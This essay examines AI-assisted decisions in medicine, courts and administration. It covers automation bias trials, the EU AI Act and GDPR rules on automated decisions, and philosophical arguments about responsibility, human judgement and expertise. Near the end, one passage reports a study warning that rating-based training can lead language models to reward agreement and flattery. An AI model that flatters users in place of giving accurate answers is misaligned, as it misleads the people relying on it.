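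Experience protects people to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, believing that a new AI product had suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

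| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost indistinguishable. A hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which of its radiologists were making real decisions. The suggestions in the experiment were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

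A second trial tested a way to make doctors more careful. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation was. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

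That is encouraging, especially as general warnings had failed in the writing experiments. A signal about a specific case shows the doctor where to look. However, the traffic light was the averaged opinion of three other language models. A doctor who sees red and re-examines the patient's symptoms makes the decision more her own, but if she simply drops the diagnosis, she is deferring to those three models instead of the one that suggested it.

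### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act has to distinguish preparing a decision from making one, because legal duties depend on the difference. The Act allows "high-risk" systems, but their providers must meet extra requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. High-risk systems include those for certain uses in eight areas, among them education, employment and the courts.

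Article 6(3) exempts a system used in one of these areas if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, performs a preparatory task, or detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. The reason, according to Recital 53, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, is that such systems usually do not materially influence the outcome. Its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking files. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

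The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrowly limit the exemption from high-risk classification. A system that handles visa applications may scan documents, put them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption for narrow procedural tasks if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", hides any of them or suggests whether the applicant is credible. Similarly, a system that gives an official general information, such as the legal provisions on a benefit, may still count as preparatory, but not if it evaluates the particular case or recommends an outcome.

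The Commission also says that a provider can't exempt a system merely by requiring a human to approve its output. Splitting the system into harmless-looking parts wouldn't exempt it either, because the Commission would assess the parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

This is close to Robbins's distinction between descriptive and evaluative outputs, and the shortlist calculation supports it. If the committee were admitting students to a university, a system could sort the applications by course and remain exempt, but not if it ranked the applicants, even though a human would make the final choice.

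But general information can also decide a case. An official who receives five relevant provisions, but not the sixth that would have entitled the applicant to a benefit, will probably refuse the benefit. The Commission's approach works better when the preparation contains an opinion than when it leaves something out.

The guidelines are still a draft, on which the Commission consulted until 23 July 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has also changed the date for the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and the rules for these eight areas will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

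Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the rule by simply having someone click "approve". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

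In December 2023 the Court of Justice considered a case in which the human worked for a different company from the one that produced the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA explained in outline how it calculates scores but wouldn't disclose how much weight it gives each factor, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

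The Court disagreed, holding in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The Court worried about a gap in people's protection if the score counted only as preparation. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Weizenbaum feared this situation in 1972, where nobody is left to answer for the machine's output.

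The SCHUFA test depends on how the recipient uses the output, whereas the AI Act's classification depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. A provider can describe its system before anyone uses it but can't know that a busy committee will stop opening the files. The SCHUFA test would cover that committee, because the AI system's output almost completely determines the result for the 180 applicants left off the list. But applying the test requires someone to find out how heavily the committee relies on the list, which the applicants aren't in a position to do.

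A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July 2026 that the proposal was still going through the legislative process, after disagreement about its content delayed a vote due on 29 June.

### Judges who use AI to draft rulings

Under recital 61 of the AI Act, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". On its own, this would allow a judge to read only the AI's draft before signing it, because a human would still sign last. The Commission's draft guidelines also cover the work done before the final decision.

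| What a court's AI system does | How the draft guidelines treat it |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a hearing | Not high-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not high-risk |
| Extracts facts from similar claims and groups the claims | May qualify for the exemption as preparation |
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Drafts a ruling, or the reasoning in it | High-risk |

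A system that drafts decisions from structured data and legal templates is high-risk even in small claims cases, because its output is so close to the decision itself.

The Commission indicates that a transcription system may also become high-risk if it goes on to summarise the key arguments from the hearing. The rule covers courts and people working on their behalf, but not the parties' lawyers. A summary that calls a witness "evasive" would therefore fall under the rule if a court's system wrote it for the judge, but not if a lawyer's system wrote it for the lawyer's own use.

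Guidance first issued to judges in England and Wales in December 2023 makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It also notes that judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. A party who suspects that a judge only skimmed an AI draft may therefore have no way to find out.

Making the judge responsible gives her a motive to read the file but not the time, and the doctors in Pakistan also had every motive to get their diagnoses right. A court that wants its judges to make real decisions has to allow enough time for reading when it calculates how many more cases each judge can hear with AI drafting.

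### Clerks, editors and other human assistants

People were preparing decisions for others long before AI. Law clerks draft opinions for judges, civil servants write the options papers from which ministers choose, and editors decide which manuscripts a publisher sees. An expert who gives a minister three options, two of them plainly unworkable, has steered the minister towards the third. One objection is therefore that if decisions prepared in this way were acceptable, there is nothing new to worry about when AI prepares them.

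The objection is right about the mechanism. The arithmetic of a shortlist is the same whoever draws it up, and Hill acknowledges that caveats were being lost before AI. He wants researchers to compare AI-assisted decisions with conventional ones, which the trials on doctors did not do. The Pakistani trial had no group that received the same errors from a respected colleague, and such a group might have done just as badly.

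The older arrangement wasn't necessarily acceptable. A judge who signs whatever her clerk puts in front of her also decides in name only, and people have long complained about such judges.

One difference between AI systems and human clerks is that many organisations may use the same model. Suppose a strong applicant applies for five scholarships, and each committee has its own clerk, who has a 0.2 probability of wrongly leaving her off the shortlist. If the clerks' mistakes are independent, the probability that all five leave her off is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five committees use the same AI system with the same instructions, the probability could be as high as one in five. Human clerks share prejudices too, so their mistakes aren't fully independent, but they rarely coincide as closely as those of a single program.

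Naaman is concerned that if a large population uses one biased model, people's opinions could move in the same direction, and he notes that a small number of voters can change the result of an election. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model may favour an opinion by accident, and that even its developers may not know.

An AI system also produces more material than a clerk. A judge who receives one memo a day from a clerk has time to question it, but an AI system can produce fifty in a morning. The AI's memos are also all polished, while a clerk's rough notes are recognisably rough. Hill expects AI to make the loss of caveats worse because it adds more intermediate documents, more quickly, and makes each one look complete.

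After a year of working with her clerks, a judge may also have learned that one is too hard on landlords and that another goes quiet when he is unsure. She can learn an AI system's habits in the same way, but a new version may replace it a few months later.

In other ways, AI makes steering easier to resist. The committee can have the system redo the shortlist with the applications in a different order and see who drops out. It can also ask for the best case for ten people who weren't on the list. A judge can request a second draft that finds for the other side, which few clerks would want to write every time, and compare the two before she decides.

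Iannuccilli builds on this idea in *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI*. "Judicial AI" here means a system that argues for several conflicting answers, as opposing lawyers would, not AI used in courts. Her example is a hospital with too few intensive-care beds. Users first write down their own thoughts, then see three options with the consequences of each. They have to explain their choice and wait for a countdown before they can send it. At the end, they can confirm the decision or start again.

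Iannuccilli presents a simulation without real users, so it is unknown whether people would think during the countdown or look at their phones. The design would at least make it harder to approve a single draft without considering another. But someone still chose the three options, which concern fairness, efficiency and human value, so a doctor who thinks the hospital should borrow beds from the next town would have to suggest that herself.

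## Moral responsibility for a decision

A hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. An AI system compares their records and drafts a recommendation, a doctor approves it, and the patient who didn't get the bed dies. When her family ask who is responsible, they could mean any of four things.

In a hospital short of beds, a patient dies after a doctor approves an AI system's recommendation, and her family asks who was responsible. They could be asking what caused her death. The recommendation, the approval and the shortage of beds all contributed, but that doesn't yet mean anyone did wrong. They could be asking who is answerable, meaning who owes them the reasons for the decision. That is the doctor, even if she chose well. They could be asking who is blameworthy, which requires that someone did wrong without a good excuse. The doctor might be, if she overlooked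 that the system was using last week's blood results. Or they could be asking who had taken responsibility in advance, such as a manager who agreed to check the system every month.

The person who takes the blame for a decision can be different from the person who made it, as in the example Zeiser (2024) mentions in *Owning Decisions* of a manager who takes the blame for her employee's decision. Zeiser also points out that someone who relied on an opaque AI system may be unable to explain her decision and still deserve blame for relying on the system.

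### The standard argument

According to a slide in a 1979 IBM presentation, "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, reproduces the slide. The same argument can be applied to AI systems whose output a person approves.

1. Someone must be responsible for any decision that can seriously harm a person.
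2. An AI system can't be responsible for anything.
3. People who merely approve its output may lack the knowledge or control that responsibility requires.
4. So people shouldn't leave serious decisions to AI systems, even with a human approving the output.

The conclusion is too broad. Some approvers know enough and are free to refuse. Where others lack that knowledge or freedom, the hospital could improve the approval process instead of giving up the system.

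The worry about knowledge and control goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, these conditions help identify who is responsible. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the man had no control over the explosion.

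Matthias then imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and implemented it correctly, and the rover's choice depended on data it had gathered since landing. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's action to be responsible for it.

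He thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so society would have to deal with the gap in its moral practice and its laws. The standard argument uses his diagnosis to conclude that people should keep decisions away from such machines, but he did not draw that conclusion himself.

Having a person approve each recommendation may not make a drafting system safer than the rover. Matthias also argued that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do. One of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. An expert could confirm every diagnosis, but if one were available, nobody would need the software. A doctor has a similar problem when she approves a recommendation based on more records than she has time to read.

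### Replies to the argument

Ignorance only sometimes excuses a person for a bad decision. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Dina Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she can't see. A classifier with a high reported success rate gives a probability that the animal is a dog. In fact, the classifier recognises wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training photographs was standing in snow. Babushkina argues that responsible people must evaluate their reasons for believing the output before they act on it, and may be to blame if they let themselves remain ignorant.

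The doctor in the hospital could have asked which blood results the system used. But if she had only two minutes for each recommendation, blaming her would be unfair. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system she barely controls, while the people who designed the system or set her workload avoid blame.

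Some philosophers think AI can be responsible for a decision, and *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends that possibility. Including AI would complete the list of those to blame, but it would not help the family much. They want someone who can explain the choice and change what the hospital does next, and blaming the software achieves neither.

Another reply is that responsibility can lie with whoever wrote the rules. Lina Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, separates original decisions, such as setting a university's admissions criteria, from derivative decisions, such as working out which applicants meet them. Her example is a nurse who follows hospital guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and the woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible.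 Alrawashdeh would therefore keep computers out of original decisions but allow them to make derivative ones, provided a person accepts responsibility for what the computers do.

She counts judges' decisions as derivative, which exposes a weakness in the distinction. A sentencing law may allow anything from one to five years in prison, and the legislators who passed it can't explain to a defendant why he got four years.

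Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, divides Tigard's argument into two cases. If we can trace the machine's action back to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, there is still no gap, because it was a mistake to demand a culprit.

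This works well for blame. If nobody could have known that the patient would deteriorate so fast, her death is bad luck, and looking for a culprit would be unjust. If the hospital's managers bought a system that nobody could check, they are to blame for buying it.

Looking to the managers works less well for answerability. They can explain why they bought the system, but the family want to know why the other patient got the bed. If the doctor only approved the recommendation, perhaps nobody can tell them. This is a gap in answerability even when nobody is to blame, and the hospital could have prevented it by giving the doctor time to form her own view.

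### Choices for which nobody should be blamed

John Danaher argues against the assumption that someone should always be responsible. He focuses on tragic choices, in which a person has two obligations, can't meet both, and can't show that either outweighs the other. Choosing between the two patients may be such a choice.

He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. A man who believes he married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns the date was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and goes to Aruba, he may still wish he had seen New York. Similarly, a doctor who gives the bed to one patient still feels that she owed it to the other.

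People cope with tragic choices by denying that they are tragic, by handing them to someone else, or by accepting the responsibility. Handing them to someone else only moves the distress to that person. Danaher gives the example of content moderators, who review traumatic material for Facebook so that its users don't have to. He assumes that a machine suffers no distress, so letting it make the choice would reduce the distress involved. In return, people have to accept that nobody is responsible for how the machine resolves the conflict. He limits the proposal to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take account of the competing obligations.

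Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine make an allocation decision remain as responsible as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. Their decision to ask is separate from the division itself, and it can be right whatever the arbitrator decides. Danaher also argues that people shouldn't blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice.

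Danaher is probably right about blame, which can be cruel when every option was bad. But the family can accept that nobody is to blame and still want reasons. He thinks an opaque system is sometimes preferable, because spelling out a trade-off makes it harder to live with. An opaque system might spare the doctor that, but it would leave the family with no explanation.

It also matters who calls a choice tragic. The shortage of beds may have resulted from a budget decision, and the people who made it would benefit from the view that nobody is responsible. Danaher recognises that people may use machines to hide their own part in a decision. He wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, and insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

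Danaher's proposal gives little support to the usual arrangement, in which AI drafts and a human approves. A doctor who must approve the AI's recommendation is still choosing between two patients. She bears the burden he hoped to remove, and she knows less about the case than if she had worked through it herself.

### Susienka on bearing the moral weight

These arguments all begin with something going wrong. But in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that a decision by AI can wrong someone even if human experts agree that it is correct. She writes that in some cases such a decision "would itself be an injustice".

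Susienka's argument relies on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as human moral agents. Nobody has to earn it, so a convicted burglar is owed as much of it as his judge. When a decision affects something as basic as a person's liberty or health, she thinks this respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision. That person has to endorse the judgement as right for this individual, knowing what it will mean for his life, and be the one who tells him.

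In her view, an AI system can't do this because it has no self-awareness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability. A human who only passes on its output doesn't do it either. So if a system sentences a man to life in prison and a clerk reads out the result, nobody has borne the weight of the decision, and the man has not received the respect he was owed.

Unlike a responsibility gap, where no one responsible can be found, Susienka's cases include a person who has a duty to the individual concerned and has handed it over. A judge owes justice and respect to the defendant in her courtroom, and a doctor owes care to a particular patient. Making the system more accurate, or making someone liable for its errors, wouldn't restore what the defendant or the patient has lost.

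The judge also benefits the law itself, because having to apply a punishment to the man in front of her may lead her to doubt that anyone should receive it. Susienka draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society every statement of what the law requires raises the question of whether people should follow it. A system that predicts what judges would decide under existing law doesn't raise that question.

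Citizens owe one another something similar, because together they make decisions that shape each other's lives. Susienka follows the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy depends on people having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. She imagines AI systems that work out people's preferences from their data and act for them. If a town set its housing policy this way, most residents might get what they want without having considered what they owe the families who need somewhere to live, and they might stop seeing the policy as theirs. In this case the people who hand over the decision bear the loss, and Susienka thinks it also degrades their dignity.

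Her argument for keeping the decision human rests, for judges and doctors, on who has the standing to make it. For citizens, the reason is largely that taking part develops their capacity for moral agency.

Susienka's argument is weaker where it relies on the claims that AI judges people by statistics about others and that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. Doctors also rely on what happened to other patients, and a current AI system can read a defendant's whole file and discuss circumstances that no table of risk factors would include. The argument is stronger where it rests on the relationship between the person judging and the person judged, which better data would not change.

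Human judges don't always bear the moral weight of their decisions either. A magistrate with forty cases in a morning may barely look at the defendants. Susienka says it is so much the worse for us if such decisions leave us unmoved, which suggests that her criticism applies to the magistrate as well as the machine. Her argument supports a right to a decision by an attentive human, which requires more than a human signature.

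Susienka concedes that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would not rule out an AI judge for people who have suffered from biased courts and may prefer one. If a defendant can give up a human decision, the right to one seems to belong to him. But he can't consent on behalf of the judge, whose dignity is also at stake in her view. She mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and thinks it should prompt people to ask how they came to trust each other so little.

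### A human decision or a better one

The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. He proposed instead a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cary Coglianese endorses this in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*.

In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq says people are entitled to treatment by a well-calibrated instrument, but not to a correct decision. He warns that human review of individual cases can make matters worse. Suppose pupils can appeal against their grades, and most of those who do have wealthy parents and deserved their low grades. If human reviewers raise some of those grades, more grades will be wrong. He would rather test and improve the whole system.

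A numerical example illustrates the case against Susienka. Suppose a court's judges wrongly imprison 50 of every 1,000 defendants, and an AI system would wrongly imprison 20. Keeping the judges gives all 1,000 defendants a human decision but sends 30 more innocent people to prison. Most of those 30 would surely choose the AI system. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, which seems unavoidable here, though she could still say that defendants lose something without a human decision.

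Solove and Matsumi (2024) doubt the assumption behind comparisons like this, that the machine makes the same decision as a person, only better. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, they argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, and that this changes the decision itself. A parole board might ask whether a prisoner has changed, while a risk score estimates how likely he is to be arrested again. The board cannot rely on combining the two either, because people often review algorithmic output badly.

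The effect of Huq's proposed right to a better decision depends on what "better" includes. If it covers only the outcome, the proposal leaves out what Susienka thinks defendants are owed. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Huq also includes values such as due process and privacy. But once "better" can include how people are treated, it could also include having a person bear the weight of the decision. The right would then sometimes require a human to decide.

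### Explanations and uncertain judges

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) argues that both sides of this dispute rely on a bad argument. Hercules is the ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

Defenders of human judges often say that judges can explain their decisions and machines can't. Cox says people want two things from an explanation, a description of the reasons that actually produced the decision and a justification that gives reasons for accepting it. A defendant wants what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the two match, so that nobody can hide a prejudice behind a respectable argument.

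She argues that human judges often fail to give one, even when they are honest and reason well, because they are uncertain what they ought to do. A simplified case shows how this can happen. A landlord wants to evict a tenant after informally promising that she could stay. The judge thinks it 60% likely that such a promise shouldn't bind him. But she considers a wrongful eviction ten times as bad as wrongly making a landlord keep his tenant. If the smaller wrong counts as 1, the expected costs are:

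evicting the tenant: 0.4 × 10 = 4

letting her stay: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

A judge lets a tenant stay and writes an opinion arguing that a promise is binding, though she thinks it probably isn't. Her decision is reasonable, but the opinion leaves out her reason for it. If we accept such explanations from judges, we can't disqualify machines just because their explanations don't match how they reached their decisions.

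Cox then turns to the argument for better decisions, which assumes that people know what "better" means or can simply pick a standard and build it into the machine. A system built on the view the judge thinks most likely to be right would evict the tenant, because it would ignore how much worse one mistake is than the other. Picking one view can also go wrong when that view ranks two options equally. If every other view the judge takes seriously favours one of them, she should choose that one, but a system built only on the picked view would still rank them equally.

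This objection applies most clearly to systems with a fixed objective. Cox acknowledges that engineers are already working on machines that represent uncertainty about what people want. A judge could also ask a language model to argue both views and weigh the two possible mistakes.

Cox calls the remaining question the scope of choice, meaning whether people should settle an uncertain moral question once, with a rule for thousands of cases, or face it again in each case. Self-driving cars probably need a rule, because there is no time to deliberate before a crash. Courts may exist to confront hard cases one at a time. Cox doesn't claim to have a general answer.

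AI drafting can change how many people one choice affects without anyone deciding that it should. If every housing judge in a country uses the same model, and it tends to write that informal promises don't bind landlords, the model may settle that question for all the tenants who come before them, even though each judge signs separately. This gives judges a reason to think through such cases themselves, whether or not they accept Susienka's view of dignity.

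### Answering for a draft

An essay in Social Europe describes a dispute on Danish television. The entrepreneur Martin Thorborg had used AI while writing his autobiography, and the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told him he therefore hadn't written it himself. The essay argues against her view, using Michel Foucault's idea that an author's name identifies someone who can be called on to answer for a text. On this view, Thorborg is the author if he understands the book, could have changed its direction, and can defend what it says.

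Someone can be able to defend a text without being its author. A lawyer, for example, may be able to defend every clause of a contract that her colleague drafted. Readers of an autobiography may also care who wrote the sentences. For a court ruling or a medical decision, however, being able to answer for the text matters more than having written it. People have long accepted that a minister is answerable for a speech that a civil servant wrote.

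The essay supports its case with a 2026 trial of 70 clinicians. They scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 82% when AI gave a second opinion after their own, and 85% when AI went first and they evaluated its assessment. These figures measure accuracy, not how well the clinicians could explain their diagnoses. The clinicians scored highest when AI went first, but a doctor working in that order is also least likely to have formed her own view beforehand. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a small gain in accuracy and doctors who can answer more fully for their decisions.

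Promising to take the blame isn't enough to make someone answerable. Zeiser mentions "blank check responsibility", in which a person agrees in advance to be responsible for whatever a machine does. This would give the family in the hospital someone to blame or sue, and it might make that person more careful, but it would not enable her to explain why the other patient got the bed.

Zeiser also requires that a decision reflect the values of the person who makes it. He describes a recruiter, Susan, who uses an AI system to rank applicants without fully understanding how it weighs experience against other qualities. He argues that the decision doesn't become hers just because her priorities happen to match the system's weighting. She needs to know and endorse what the ranking rewards, or be able to adjust the system to her own priorities.

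A judge might read an AI draft that sentences a burglar to three years and agree with the length because of the harm to the victim. But the system might have arrived at three years partly because the burglar has no fixed address, which it treated as a sign that he would reoffend. If she signs without noticing this, the sentence is the length she wanted, but it also penalises the man for being homeless, which she never decided to do.

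Suppose an AI system drafts a three-year sentence for a burglar, and his lack of an address influenced the draft. If the draft mentions that reason, the judge can strike it out and check whether three years still seems right. If the draft doesn't mention it, reading more carefully won't reveal it, so she has to work out a sentence from the case file herself and compare it with the draft. She can then explain to the burglar's lawyer why he got three years and not two, without asking the system, and approving the draft is enough for her to take responsibility for the sentence.

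Requiring the draft to record exactly how the judge reached her decision would be too strict, since, as Cox shows, judges' own opinions often fail that test. She should be able to give her real reasons if someone entitled to them asks. She could also meet Susienka's standard if she considered what three years in prison would mean for this man. Susienka doubts that judges who only review AI output will often override it, given the pressure to conform and save time. That is a good reason for courts to be careful about introducing such drafts, but it doesn't show that a judge who has thought the case through fails to bear the weight of the decision.

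The doctor's case is different, because a prognosis is a prediction and not a decision. Suppose she reads a cancer patient a paragraph from an AI system estimating that he has about fourteen months to live. Doctors have always quoted survival figures that they didn't calculate, and it would be strange to insist that she produce a less accurate estimate of her own. Susienka's argument applies to how she communicates the estimate.

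Suppose a patient asks his doctor whether the estimate in an AI-drafted paragraph accounts for his decision to stop chemotherapy. If she doesn't know, she is only reporting the output and may be misleading him. She should have found out before seeing him. He then asks whether he will be well enough to travel to his daughter's wedding in June, which the paragraph doesn't cover. If she has studied his scans and knows how he coped with the last treatment, she can tell him what she thinks and how unsure she is, and it hardly matters who wrote the paragraph she began with.

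## Expertise and the question of who judges better

Competence is a reason to keep a judgement human only if a human would make it better than an AI system. The people most likely to do so are experts, such as a doctor who has studied her patient's scans and remembers how he coped with his last treatment. Researchers who study what experts know and how they learned it mostly admire what they find, but those who compare experts' accuracy with that of a simple formula are mostly less impressed.

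### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing the physics, and learning the physics wouldn't help her ride. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and thought science and medicine depend on it too. An apprentice who works beside a master picks it up, including parts the master doesn't know he has.

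An AI system trained on text may learn some of what experts know but can't explain, because text contains more than its writers meant to put there. Few English speakers can explain why "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" doesn't, yet language models get the order right because they learned from sentences whose writers were thinking about something else. Text can't supply knowledge that leaves no trace in writing, which may include how a swollen abdomen feels under the hand.

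Training by feedback doesn't require experts to explain what they know. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and adjust after each result, without anyone explaining what a good position looks like. Its engineers can't fully state what it has learned, so it has something like tacit knowledge.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages of acquiring a skill in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice driver follows a fixed rule, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues that no rule defines exactly, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a plan and feels responsible for how it turns out. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do. An expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without first having to decide.

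Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus tested whether expert chess depends on step-by-step calculation. They had Julio Kaplan, a chess master, add up numbers he heard about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, so he can't have been relying much on such calculation.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who described five stages of learning a skill, concluded that computers would not get past competence because they followed rules. This was a fair criticism of the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves, and programs that learned from their own games later became far stronger than any human. The five stages may still describe how people learn, but they don't limit a machine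 that learns from text or feedback, since neither kind of training requires anyone to write down an expert's rules.

### Talking about a practice and contributing to it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the work as its practitioners do. Collins had spent some thirty years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In a 2006 test, he and a physicist from the field answered the same seven technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to identify which answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins.

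Collins and Evans would rank reading below interactional expertise, the fluency they think people gain through long conversation with members of a field. Someone who only reads the journals doesn't learn which published results everybody in the field quietly ignores. A language model trained on text has the same gap, even though it looks like an extreme case of interactional expertise. The gap is narrower now that specialists do so much of their talking online.

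But fluency is often enough for judging. Managers and peer reviewers regularly assess work they could not do themselves, so an AI system that can only talk about surgery might still assess a surgeon's plan. The distinction also gives less reason to reserve work for humans in fields where the contribution is itself text. A model that writes a working program has contributed to the software, and training by feedback can produce such contributory expertise wherever something checks the results. This training does not give the system a body, so Collins and Evans's account best supports keeping judgements human when they depend on physical examination or manual work.

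### Two conditions for trusting intuition

An expert can have deep tacit knowledge of a field and still be wrong about it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reached the same view of when intuition deserves trust. They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings back a stored pattern that supplies the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

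Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An AI system trained on the literature of the time would have missed some of these cues and might have got others backwards. But the researchers then wrote a training programme for new nurses, so a later system could have learned the cues from text.

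Stock traders fail the first condition, because public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

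A 1992 review by James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people perform well or badly. Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters did well. College admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and psychiatrists did badly, and these are among the people whose judgement opponents of automation most want to protect. Doctors and nurses appeared on both lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. They can't easily tell which tasks they are good at, since people feel just as confident when they lack skill.

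AI trained by feedback needs the same two conditions. It can become excellent at chess, where the rules never change and every game has a result. Scholarship decisions give both the AI and the committee much less to learn from, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

Developers also train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating may show only that the answer pleased someone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the first version of a study of doctors working with GPT-4, warns that such training can reward agreement and flattery. The feedback the model receives is then as misleading as the typhoid doctor's, because it would look good even if the model's answers were wrong.

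### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic case against expert judgement in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which someone combines the facts about a person in their head, with statistical prediction, which uses a formula or table. Grove and Meehl recall in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the statistical method did at least as well in every study, once they had corrected an error in one that Meehl had scored for the clinicians.

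The formulas were often crude. In a 1943 study, counsellors read first-year college students' test scores, personality inventories and eight-page personal records, interviewed the students, and then predicted their college marks. An equation that used only an aptitude score and school marks was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

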